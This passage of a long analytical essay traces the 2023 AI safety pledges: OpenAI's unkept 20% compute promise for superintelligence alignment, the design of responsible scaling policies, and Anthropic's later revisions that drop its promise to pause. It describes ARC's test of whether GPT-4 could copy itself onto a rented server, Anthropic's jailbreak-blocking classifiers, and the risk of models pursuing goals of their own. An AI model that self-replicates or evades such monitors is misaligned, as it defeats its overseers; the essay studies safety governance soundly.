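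| The same total, nearly all in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Alignment researchers would get fifteen times as much computing power under the most generous reading as under the two least generous. The phrase "secured to date" rules out the most generous reading, but the text fits any of the others. A company could therefore keep its promise of "20%" by using little more than 1% of its computing power for alignment over the four years.

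### Why OpenAI made it

The research plan originated inside OpenAI before the surge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike's earlier alignment team was already working on training AI to do alignment research, and that most of its members moved to the new team. Leike told Filan that Superalignment was basically a new name for the half of the 2022 team that had studied problems AI did not have yet. In Leike's account, the promise of compute followed from the plan, because researchers who intended to turn computing power into alignment research needed to know they would have it.

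The size of the promise had less to do with research. Leike said the team did not know how much computing power it would need, and that it might be much less than 20% or a lot more. The team wanted a number large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so large that people would doubt whether the company could still train frontier models. The number was therefore meant partly for an audience, probably other researchers. OpenAI ended the announcement by inviting job applications, especially from machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. The team had about 20 people and hoped to have about 30 by the end of the year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had alignment teams too, and researchers who need chips for their experiments would naturally compare what each company offered.

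OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing staff, as Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left in 2020 to found Anthropic. According to a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, quoted at length in thezvi's blog commentary *OpenAI #16*, Altman had been talking about endowing a prize, but over several meetings in the spring of 2023 he dropped the idea and argued for a team inside the company. Leike told the magazine that the promise of compute had worked well as a "retention tool". He had left OpenAI on bad terms by then, which may have coloured the remark, but it fits the hiring appeal he put his name to in 2023. The magazine also describes Altman recruiting with talk of grand investments in safety in late 2022, when the public alarm had barely begun.

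The argument that the promise was public relations rests mostly on timing. Altman changed his mind about the prize in the same spring as the pause letter and his Senate testimony. He signed the extinction statement five weeks before the announcement, in which OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction". After publicly placing the danger alongside nuclear war, he would have looked strange without a plan to deal with it. Leike told Wiblin he was really happy with how far ChatGPT had shifted the conversation about AI risk.

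But nobody who was present has said that polls or press coverage prompted the promise. Leike told Wiblin that "nobody forced" OpenAI to make it. He was hiring at the time and had every reason to present his employer as sincere, so his statement is only moderate evidence, and it is stronger evidence against a government demand than against a wish for good press. The subject of the promise is better evidence that public alarm didn't prompt it. Newspaper readers in 2023 were worried about fraud, jobs and privacy, and using a fifth of OpenAI's chips to align superintelligence would have done nothing about any of them.

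Sutskever and Leike most likely wanted the compute because they took the problem seriously, and Altman probably agreed at least partly because the promise would help keep and attract researchers who did too. The public mood may have made a bold announcement more appealing. Without the surge, OpenAI would probably still have had the team, since most of its members already worked there, but it might not have published a percentage.

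### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it had to give up on more ambitious ideas.

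OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike wrote much the same under his own name when he resigned: "Sometimes we were struggling for compute".

The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The estimate came from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, according to thezvi. Some of them may also have been Kahn's sources, so the two investigations may not be fully independent. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

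Whether 1% to 2% broke the promise depends on which row of the table applies. The team lasted less than a year, so the relevant column is the first year. The figure is far short of 20% and clearly short of 5%, but it would fit a plan to use nearly all the computing power in the fourth year. That plan would have made some sense. Leike told Filan that GPT-4 was not smart enough to be much use for alignment research, so the part of the project that needed the most chips could not start yet, and he told Wiblin that none of the team's methods were ready to run at scale. Computing power that other teams used for work on superintelligence would also count toward the promise, but no published breakdown shows how much there was.

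The refusals are harder to defend than the low total. Managers who meant to deliver the chips later could have told the team when to expect them. Instead, in the New Yorker's account, Murati told Leike to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, at least one senior executive did not think OpenAI had to keep the promise, even later.

### When the refusals began

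Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back after the staff rebelled. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, lost his board seat. He never returned to work or helped run the team again, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips.

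One source disagreed and said that the problems had existed from the beginning. The two accounts partly agree, since trouble that worsened in November must have existed before then. But none of the sources dated the first refusal, and a team with no methods ready for large-scale use may not have made many large requests in its first few months. The safest conclusion is that refusals were common by the winter of 2023–24 and that some probably came earlier.

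Even the later date counts against the idea that OpenAI let the promise lapse because pressure had faded. The board crisis came in the same month as the Bletchley summit and less than three weeks after Biden signed his executive order. Pew found public concern almost as high in mid-2025 as in the summer of 2023. Some news coverage may have moved on by the spring of 2024, when Leike complained about the past few months, but the trouble had started before then. Sutskever's loss of influence after he tried to remove the chief executive explains the timing better, because conviction inside a company protects a promise only while the people who hold it have influence.

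Public pressure could hardly have protected the promise anyway, because nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided up its chips. Departing employees had strong reasons to keep quiet, because the company made them sign agreements under which it could take back their shares if they criticised it. When the news site Vox revealed this in May 2024, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

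### The end of the team and OpenAI's replies

Sutskever left and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on making later ones safe. They may have honestly changed their minds about which research is useful. If so, OpenAI no longer believed in the research for which it had promised the compute.

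By the end of the month OpenAI had announced a new safety committee with Altman among its leaders (Morris 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Staff continued to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance staff because he no longer trusted its leaders, estimated that nearly half of the people working on long-term risks had left within several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Another former employee, Saunders (2024), testified to a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

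In a letter of 22 July 2024, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators had already asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. They cited Kahn's investigation. They worded their question more loosely than the original promise, mentioning neither superintelligence nor the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

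Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. In his letter, he described the promise as always having covered safety work across the company, and gave no figure for how much OpenAI had devoted so far. In a 1 August post reproduced by LatestLY, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described this as reaffirming the pledge.

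OpenAI was partly right about its promise, since Leike had said in 2023 that the compute was not only for his team. But the company had promised it for superintelligence alignment, and had described the safety of current models as separate work. For example, if OpenAI had promised 20 chips and used 3 for superintelligence alignment and 17 for filtering abuse and testing new versions of ChatGPT, it would have kept the promise as Kwon described it but delivered only 15% of what it originally promised. Pressure from the senators led OpenAI to give a public reassurance within weeks, but there is no sign that it changed how the company allocated its computing power.

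In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, the same percentage as in its promise (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring would easily count as a safety effort under Altman's wording, though it is not obviously research on aligning superintelligence. The four years of the original promise run until July 2027. If OpenAI's fleet had grown as in the table, it could still deliver the smallest version of the promise in the final year by setting aside 2.5% of its chips. It is less clear who would use them. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing."

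## The researchers and founders who designed scaling policies

Scaling policies also began with researchers who had worried about AI for years before most voters did. Some worked at frontier companies, and others had left one to join a small non-profit that tested the companies' models. There is strong evidence that they came up with the idea. It is harder to show that they wanted it for reasons unrelated to the 2023 alarm, and harder still to show that companies would have adopted it without that alarm.

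### Parts older than ChatGPT

A scaling policy needs a promise to hold back when AI reaches a certain level and a test for whether it has reached that level. OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its charter of April 2018. If another project that took safety seriously came close to building AI better than people at most paid work, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It made this if-then commitment more than four years before ChatGPT, but it had no test for the trigger and would have judged for itself when the condition was met.

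Several of OpenAI's researchers then left to found Anthropic, which announced its first funding in May 2021. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes the announcement, which said the company planned to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them. In March 2022 Dario Amodei described the founders' bet as "scaling plus safety". A company with that strategy eventually needs a rule for what to do when scaling gets ahead of safety, but the founders say they first discussed one in late 2022.

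The tests for dangerous capabilities came earlier that year. In the comments on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a post on an AI safety forum, a former teammate of the researchers Beth Barnes and Jade Leung recalls them discussing such tests in the spring of 2022. The teammate thinks the idea was mostly theirs but says it may have come from Anthropic. Another commenter remembers Barnes starting her own testing group that June. Forum memories are weak evidence, but an interview with Barnes in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) also dates her work to the summer of 2022 at the latest.

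The people who tested the companies' models had often been colleagues of the people who built them. Barnes's group, ARC Evals, began as part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) and later became the independent non-profit METR. Barnes had worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI. The hostile essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* points out that Christiano had worked at OpenAI with Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic.

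OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and started recruiting outside testers the same month, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. The company eventually consulted more than 50 experts, and ARC examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

Barnes (2023) explains the method in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. The testers wrote a short program that let a model run commands on a server, reason in writing and hand parts of a job to fresh copies of itself. They gave it a task that an escaping AI would have to complete, such as renting a server and installing a copy of itself there. When the model made a mistake, they corrected it by hand and let the model continue. They considered a model close to having the ability if it finished the task after three corrections, and further away if five new kinds of mistake appeared.

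For GPT-4, a person also had to act as the model's web browser, and the testers could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. ARC concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. But the test had no agreed consequence, and in June 2023 Barnes was still working out when an evaluator should tell a company not to release a model.

In May 2023, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper led by a team at DeepMind with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, proposed that companies test models for dangerous capabilities and the tendency to use them, and let the results guide decisions about training, release and security. The paper shows that researchers at three competing companies agreed on much of the structure of a scaling policy four months before any company had one. It doesn't show that the idea is older than the surge, because it came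 out two months after the pause letter.

### From one cap to several thresholds

Anthropic later published a conversation among its founders in which Amodei traced the policy to talks with Christiano in late 2022. They first considered a cap, under which the company would stop scaling at a particular point until it had solved certain safety problems. But it seemed strange to stop once and then resume with no further checks, so they replaced the cap with a series of thresholds. At each one the company would test its model and strengthen its safety and security measures.

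Amodei thought other companies would be less likely to adopt a policy that came from a competitor, so Christiano set out to design it as a third party. This is a recollection from years later, and "late 2022" could mean just before or just after ChatGPT's release on 30 November.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is firmer evidence. In it, published on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter, Anthropic said it would soon promise publicly not to develop models past "a certain capability threshold" unless it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models and their safety. These plans included most of what makes up a scaling policy, six months before Anthropic published one. The pause letter cannot have prompted the document, although ChatGPT might have affected its timing. Anthropic said it felt "timely" to set out its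 views because more people had become aware of AI progress.

On the same day, Holden Karnofsky began a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he had co-founded, to help ARC write AI safety standards that major companies would be likely to accept. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI*, Karnofsky (2023) reported "significant interest from some AI labs" in regulating themselves this way, but did not name them. He posted this on 23 February, so at least some companies were interested before the pause letter, GPT-4's release or the White House meeting. Karnofsky also had a family tie to Anthropic, a company likely to adopt such standards, because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

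By June ARC was drafting the standards. Barnes wanted companies to scale up models more capable than GPT-4 in fairly small steps, and only after careful tests or with a safety argument they could disclose. A company that multiplied its training compute by 100 in one step would see the first warning signs only in the finished model. If it tripled the compute each time, it could test four models on the way, at 3, 9, 27 and 81 times the original amount.

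ARC Evals, now METR, set out the finished concept on 26 September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The post credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Amodei remembers Anthropic publishing its own policy within a month or two of Christiano announcing the concept. But the ARC Evals post cites an Anthropic post on responsible scaling, so Anthropic had presumably seen Christiano's version in private.

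### The five components

METR wanted every policy to address five questions. The table applies them to one of METR's examples, a model that could help make biological weapons. The details of testing and outside review are invented.

| Component | What the company has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which abilities would make it unsafe to continue scaling | The model can guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work |
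| Protections | Which safeguards it needs to contain the danger | Users cannot get this help, and thieves cannot steal the weights |
| Evaluation | How it will catch early warning signs in time | Biologists test each larger model before training goes further |
| Response | Whether it will pause if it cannot improve its safeguards quickly | It withholds the model, even from its own staff, until the safeguards against misuse work |
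| Accountability | How others can check that it follows the policy, and how it may change the policy | Outside reviewers see the test results, and the company announces changes in advance |

The components depend on one another. A company with limits but no evaluations might pass a limit without noticing. If it tests but has not decided how to respond, it will have to decide while a finished model is waiting and customers want it. In METR's example, poor security has a different consequence from poor safeguards against misuse. The company must protect the weights it already has as well as it can, and must not develop more models with the same ability until its security is good enough. For AI that could cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might require an indefinite pause.

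METR also proposed an escape clause, because cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones went ahead. A company could keep scaling if it believed that its competitors' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Using the clause would be embarrassing, because the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was doing so, that its own scaling was no longer safe, and that its AI was part of an immediate catastrophic risk.

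Scaling policies relied on tests that were still primitive. *ARC Evals new report*, which discussed the group's first public report, described its work as a "pilot study". In September, METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught real dangers without constant false alarms.

### A promise that sceptics could sign

METR intended the policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would continue unless tests found dangerous abilities.

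To illustrate why this could work, suppose a pause would cost a company $100 million. A promise to pause immediately costs it the full amount. If the company promises to pause only if a model passes a limit before the safeguards are ready, the expected cost is $100 million multiplied by the chance of that happening. An executive who puts the chance at 5% expects to lose $5 million and may sign for the sake of good relations. A campaigner who puts it at 60% thinks the same promise will probably lead to a pause, so their different estimates allow both to support it.

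The agreement is fragile for the same reason. If models approach the limit while safeguards are still far off, the executive's estimate might rise to 60%, and the expected loss from keeping the promise would rise from 5 to 60. A company therefore has the strongest reason to rewrite a conditional promise just before the condition is met.

METR's wording of the appeal to both sides clearly came from the 2023 argument over a pause, but Barnes had already made the underlying argument in her talk. She expected companies to agree more easily to commitments that depended on abilities they did not expect soon, or at all. *Standards and regulation*, a reading list on AI standards, dates the talk to 20 March 2023, two days before the pause letter. She probably gave it earlier, since she treated a model older than GPT-4 as one of the most capable available to the public. The designers had therefore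 planned to win over sceptics before the letter made a moratorium the main alternative.

### The quarrel over a pause

Some people who feared AI as much as the designers did thought the policies would weaken the case for stopping AI development. The debate took place mainly on AI safety forums in the autumn of 2023, and both sides mostly agreed that AI might kill everyone.

Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) made the boldest case for the policies. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, disclosed that he had helped draft the company's policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into scaling policies. He expected companies to give up possible future profits more readily than current ones. Governments could then make the policies compulsory, he argued,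 because they are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of firms follow a standard and the rest do not. He thought that supporters of a pause had no policy definite enough for a government to adopt.

In a long reply to Hubinger, one critic accused METR of presenting supporters of a moratorium as unrealistic extremists. The critic argued that whether a moratorium is realistic depends partly on what respected organisations say about it, so Anthropic and ARC made one less likely each time they dismissed the idea. The critic also complained that the existing commitments were vague about safeguards for the most dangerous systems, and worried that politicians would think too highly of the commitments. But the critic was not convinced that anyone was diluting the debate on purpose.

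Another commenter objected that the name "responsible scaling policy" implies that scaling will continue, just as "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will continue. This commenter also feared that safety advocates would accept a policy they thought implied a later pause, and that companies would interpret it differently when it mattered.

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between two people worried about AI, one speaker called Anthropic's policy an "IOU" because it left the most important decisions until later. The speaker also doubted that any safety test could survive the economic pressure on companies to pass it. Most people in AI safety already worked for the companies, and the speaker feared that objections would count for less if critics waited. The speaker thought "conditional pause commitments" was a more honest name for such policies.

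The other speaker agreed about the name but thought a written policy gave outsiders something definite to criticise and employees something to point to when they objected. This speaker estimated about a 60% chance that Anthropic would fill in the next level of its policy within two years, provided its models had not reached the preceding level by then. The first speaker was alarmed by the 40% chance that it would not, because the policy would then have got people "off of Anthropic's back" and delivered little.

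METR edited its post on 26 October in response to some of this criticism. Readers had worried that the post seemed to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause that the whole world could reliably enforce. In the revised text, METR says that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks well enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation, "now or in the future".

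The dates make it unlikely that anyone invented scaling policies to deflect calls for a pause. Amodei and Christiano started from a cap on scaling, which is a kind of pause, and Anthropic had announced its plan before the pause letter appeared. The policies also cannot explain why no company accepted the letter's proposal, because the proposed six months had ended four days before METR's post.

A policy can still be useful for deflection, whatever its designers intended. In the founders' conversation, the founder responsible for Anthropic's computing power described the policy as "extremely useful" with outsiders who expected slower progress, because the company could tell them that extreme safety measures would not be necessary until AI became much more powerful. This fits METR's appeal to sceptics, but it is also what the critics worried about. We can't tell whether a law or treaty imposing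 a longer moratorium would have had a better chance without the policies.

### What the designers wanted from an audience

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and later led a revision of its scaling policy that removed the promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that in 2023 he wanted to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to spread agreement about the dangers and what to do about them. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal".

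That last claim needs some caution because it helps defend the revision he was announcing. METR's 2023 post partly supports him. It contained an escape clause, so METR did not expect careful companies to stop regardless of what their rivals did. But the post also listed whether a company was prepared to pause among five things a good policy should cover. Readers in 2023 who expected a pause under some conditions had understood it correctly.

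Karnofsky's account of how the policies were supposed to work shows more about how they depended on public alarm. In his account, the promises could work without being unbreakable, because companies would try hard to meet them when "it would be embarrassing to fall short of a standard" they had publicly linked with safety. A company is embarrassed only in front of people whose opinion matters to it, and in 2023 the press and politicians were suddenly watching.

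But the audience for a pledge can also be inside the company. Karnofsky later concluded that most of the old policy's force at Anthropic came from employees knowing that their leaders had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who put that goal at risk would meet resistance. One founder compared the policy to the US Constitution and called it a "holy document". This pressure could outlast public interest as long as enough employees cared. If a company made the promise only to look good, Karnofsky expected the promise to have little effect and to disappear once it became burdensome.

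He also hoped for political will but planned for having little of it. If governments became serious about AI risk, the companies' policies would become the legal minimum. If governments did not, the policies might be the best that anyone could get. The design therefore did not depend on the alarm lasting. Without government action, however, voluntary policies would have to be enough on their own, and METR had said they could not be.

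The motives of Anthropic's founders are even harder to separate from outside pressure, because the two pushed in the same direction. One founder recalled that Harris and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had in effect told the company at a White House meeting in 2023, "We've got our eye on you guys." Others at the table said the officials were absolutely right. The founders sincerely wanted the policy, but partly because they hoped it would start what they call a race to the top, in which Anthropic would show that a safe company could succeed and rivals would copy it to satisfy regulators, recruits and customers.

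### Adoption in a quiet year

Anthropic would probably have adopted some kind of scaling policy without the surge. Its founders had discussed the idea by the end of 2022, it had promised one by March 2023, and many of its staff cared about the problem. Without so much attention on AI, it might have published the policy later or kept more of it private.

The case for other companies is much weaker. OpenAI took some precautions before the public was alarmed, writing its charter and letting outsiders test GPT-4. But the charter was vague, and the tests committed OpenAI to nothing. No frontier company had yet published a policy with thresholds and required safeguards. That may be partly because models before GPT-4 seemed too weak to need one, in which case better models would have made the policies more attractive even without public attention.

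The designers did not expect every company to volunteer. Barnes planned to have "some friendly labs" sign up to a good set of standards and then ask governments to make them mandatory for everyone. She also expected AI safety advocates to become harder to argue with as the risks became clearer, and had already noticed fewer people dismissing them as science fiction. In October 2023, when only Anthropic had a policy, Hubinger wrote that scaling policies could "live or die right now based on public support". He had heard encouraging signs from other companies and thought they might publish policies "with sufficient pressure". He was asking readers to campaign, so he had reason to exaggerate how much their support mattered, but he had also helped write Anthropic's policy and was well placed to know how willing the other companies were.

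Officials were also involved by then. METR's September post refers readers to a California state senator and to Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, who had both already spoken publicly about responsible scaling. Officials and specialists influenced each other. ARC had been testing models for self-replication for months before the White House listed self-replication among the dangers in its July commitments, and once politicians adopted the specialists' ideas, companies had a new reason to listen to the specialists.

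The alarm could easily have decided whether a company that cared only about its own costs made a pledge. A conditional promise to pause, like any pledge made to head off regulation, would have been worth its expected cost to such a company only while a law looked fairly likely. Without the alarm, Christiano and Karnofsky would probably have had one willing company and struggled to find a second.

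## Anthropic's scaling policy and the removal of its promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy was the 2023 pledge most likely to outlast the alarm, because the company would probably have written one even without it. Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

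### How the first version worked

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The models it had in 2023 needed ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need a stricter set called ASL-3. Anthropic (2026), looking back in its announcement of version 3.0, explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. The policy worked in five steps:

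1. Anthropic names a capability threshold. One threshold concerned help with weapons, and another concerned a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help.
2. It tests its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) has grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must have the next level's safeguards in place.
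4. If it cannot manage that in time, it pauses development and release.
5. By the time it builds models at one level, it must have defined the tests for the level above.

The tests also needed a sixfold margin for error. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, it could pass only at 100 units or fewer. A model that passed at 100 would be tested again at 400, still below the dangerous level.

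The pause promise had a narrow escape clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes the clause. It said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help prevent the catastrophe.

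Anthropic could also amend the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission. No regulator or outside reviewer has to agree. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

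### From a weapons test to the safeguards of May 2025

A model reaches Anthropic's weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Quick tests of biological knowledge can show that a model lacks the knowledge to help. Passing them shows very little, because a model that answers the questions correctly may still be unable to guide an amateur through the laboratory work. From October 2024, the policy required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

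In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make that case and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, though it had not found that its models were dangerous. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic had described its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. Software filters called classifiers would check each request, and each answer as the model produced it, and block dangerous ones immediately. A low-cost model would then scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer study. If someone found a jailbreak, staff would retrain the filters against it. Customers with a legitimate need, such as safety testers, could apply for lighter restrictions.

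ASL-3 also required better protection for model weights. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems. If a model's weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could get out only 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft would take 100 days. (These numbers are invented.)

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak was a more likely route to a weapon than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but changing a standard days or weeks before having to meet it gives outsiders a reason to doubt it. Karnofsky reports that staff had disagreed about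 what ASL-3 security meant. He thinks that stopping sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data.

Anthropic says the policy gave it a reason to develop stronger safeguards, especially the classifiers. Karnofsky goes further, believing the company would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP". Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Other departments then had to run the classifiers on every relevant product, keep their cost down, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners who sold the models to use the classifiers too. Many people in those departments had other priorities, and some had their own opinions about what was dangerous,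 so a written goal with leadership's support helped settle arguments.

Both accounts come from people with a reason to speak well of the policy. But the published plan came seven months before the safeguards and named the standard they had to meet, which is consistent with the policy having prompted them. Karnofsky also admits that he is unsure whether the classifiers deserved so much effort, and that the focus on weights may have taken attention from duller security work. Some other companies later built similar filters, so Anthropic might eventually have built them without the policy, though probably later or in a weaker form. This is much better evidence that a pledge changed a company's conduct than anything from the White House commitments, and the change came a year and a half after the Bletchley summit.

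### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, loosened many of the original requirements. Anthropic extended the interval for testing improvements made after training from three months to six. It replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates because it could not predict the margin with confidence. It also dropped a rule about using 1% of a model's compute to bring out hidden abilities. If a model could copy itself, Anthropic would now have to run more tests but would no longer have to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic also stopped specifying many of the individual ASL-3 controls and instead described what they had to achieve.

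Some changes made the policy stricter, including the new burden of proof, which mattered a great deal the following May. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, required written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and arranged for outside experts to comment on them.

The escape clause became much wider. Williams and Freund show that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. That developer no longer had to be a bad actor or threaten a catastrophe. Ordinary competition could therefore release Anthropic from its promise to pause, though the company would have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

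Anthropic reviewed its own compliance at the same time and admitted four lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late, replaced some test tasks without amending the policy, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one group of tests around the sixfold margin. None of these lapses seems dangerous, but in three of the four cases Anthropic changed the rule, either in addition to changing its practice or instead of doing so.

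Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that thresholds do not come in neat groups. In 2023 a critic had called the policy an IOU because it postponed the hardest decisions, and version 2.1 withdrew one of the promises to make them later.

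### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic lists its recommendations for every frontier developer but says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

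| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | No dangerous model without adequate safeguards | ASL-3 protections stay, and Anthropic explains its decisions about risk |
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the escape clause | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Effect of careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic does not have to adopt the stricter safeguards |
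| Protection of weights against states | Required at later thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |

Both situations involve what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic must delay if it is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has the dangers under control and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

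Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are about to build such models. Two of the rivals can show that their models are safe, but the third cannot. Anthropic does not have to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. The danger would also be greatest in this situation, and a pause by one company would help least.

The old promise to protect model weights from governments mattered because it was expensive to keep. RAND, an American research institute, ranks security in levels, and Level 4 should stop theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic now recommends roughly that standard to the industry for its two most demanding thresholds. To guard against new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on the threats.

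Version 3.0 also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. For any model past the threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. Anthropic was still doing this work, and published a report on that risk the same day as the announcement, but under version 3.0 it no longer promised to produce the written case.

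### A roadmap and risk reports in place of the promise

Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. In one, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "ambitious, yet achievable" rather than hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

The goals vary in difficulty. One was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, which is much easier than succeeding at them. Anthropic had launched them by 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, and it replaced this goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a harder goal, which was to find jailbreaks in the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty together. The company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and met the goal on 6 October 2026,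 after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April.

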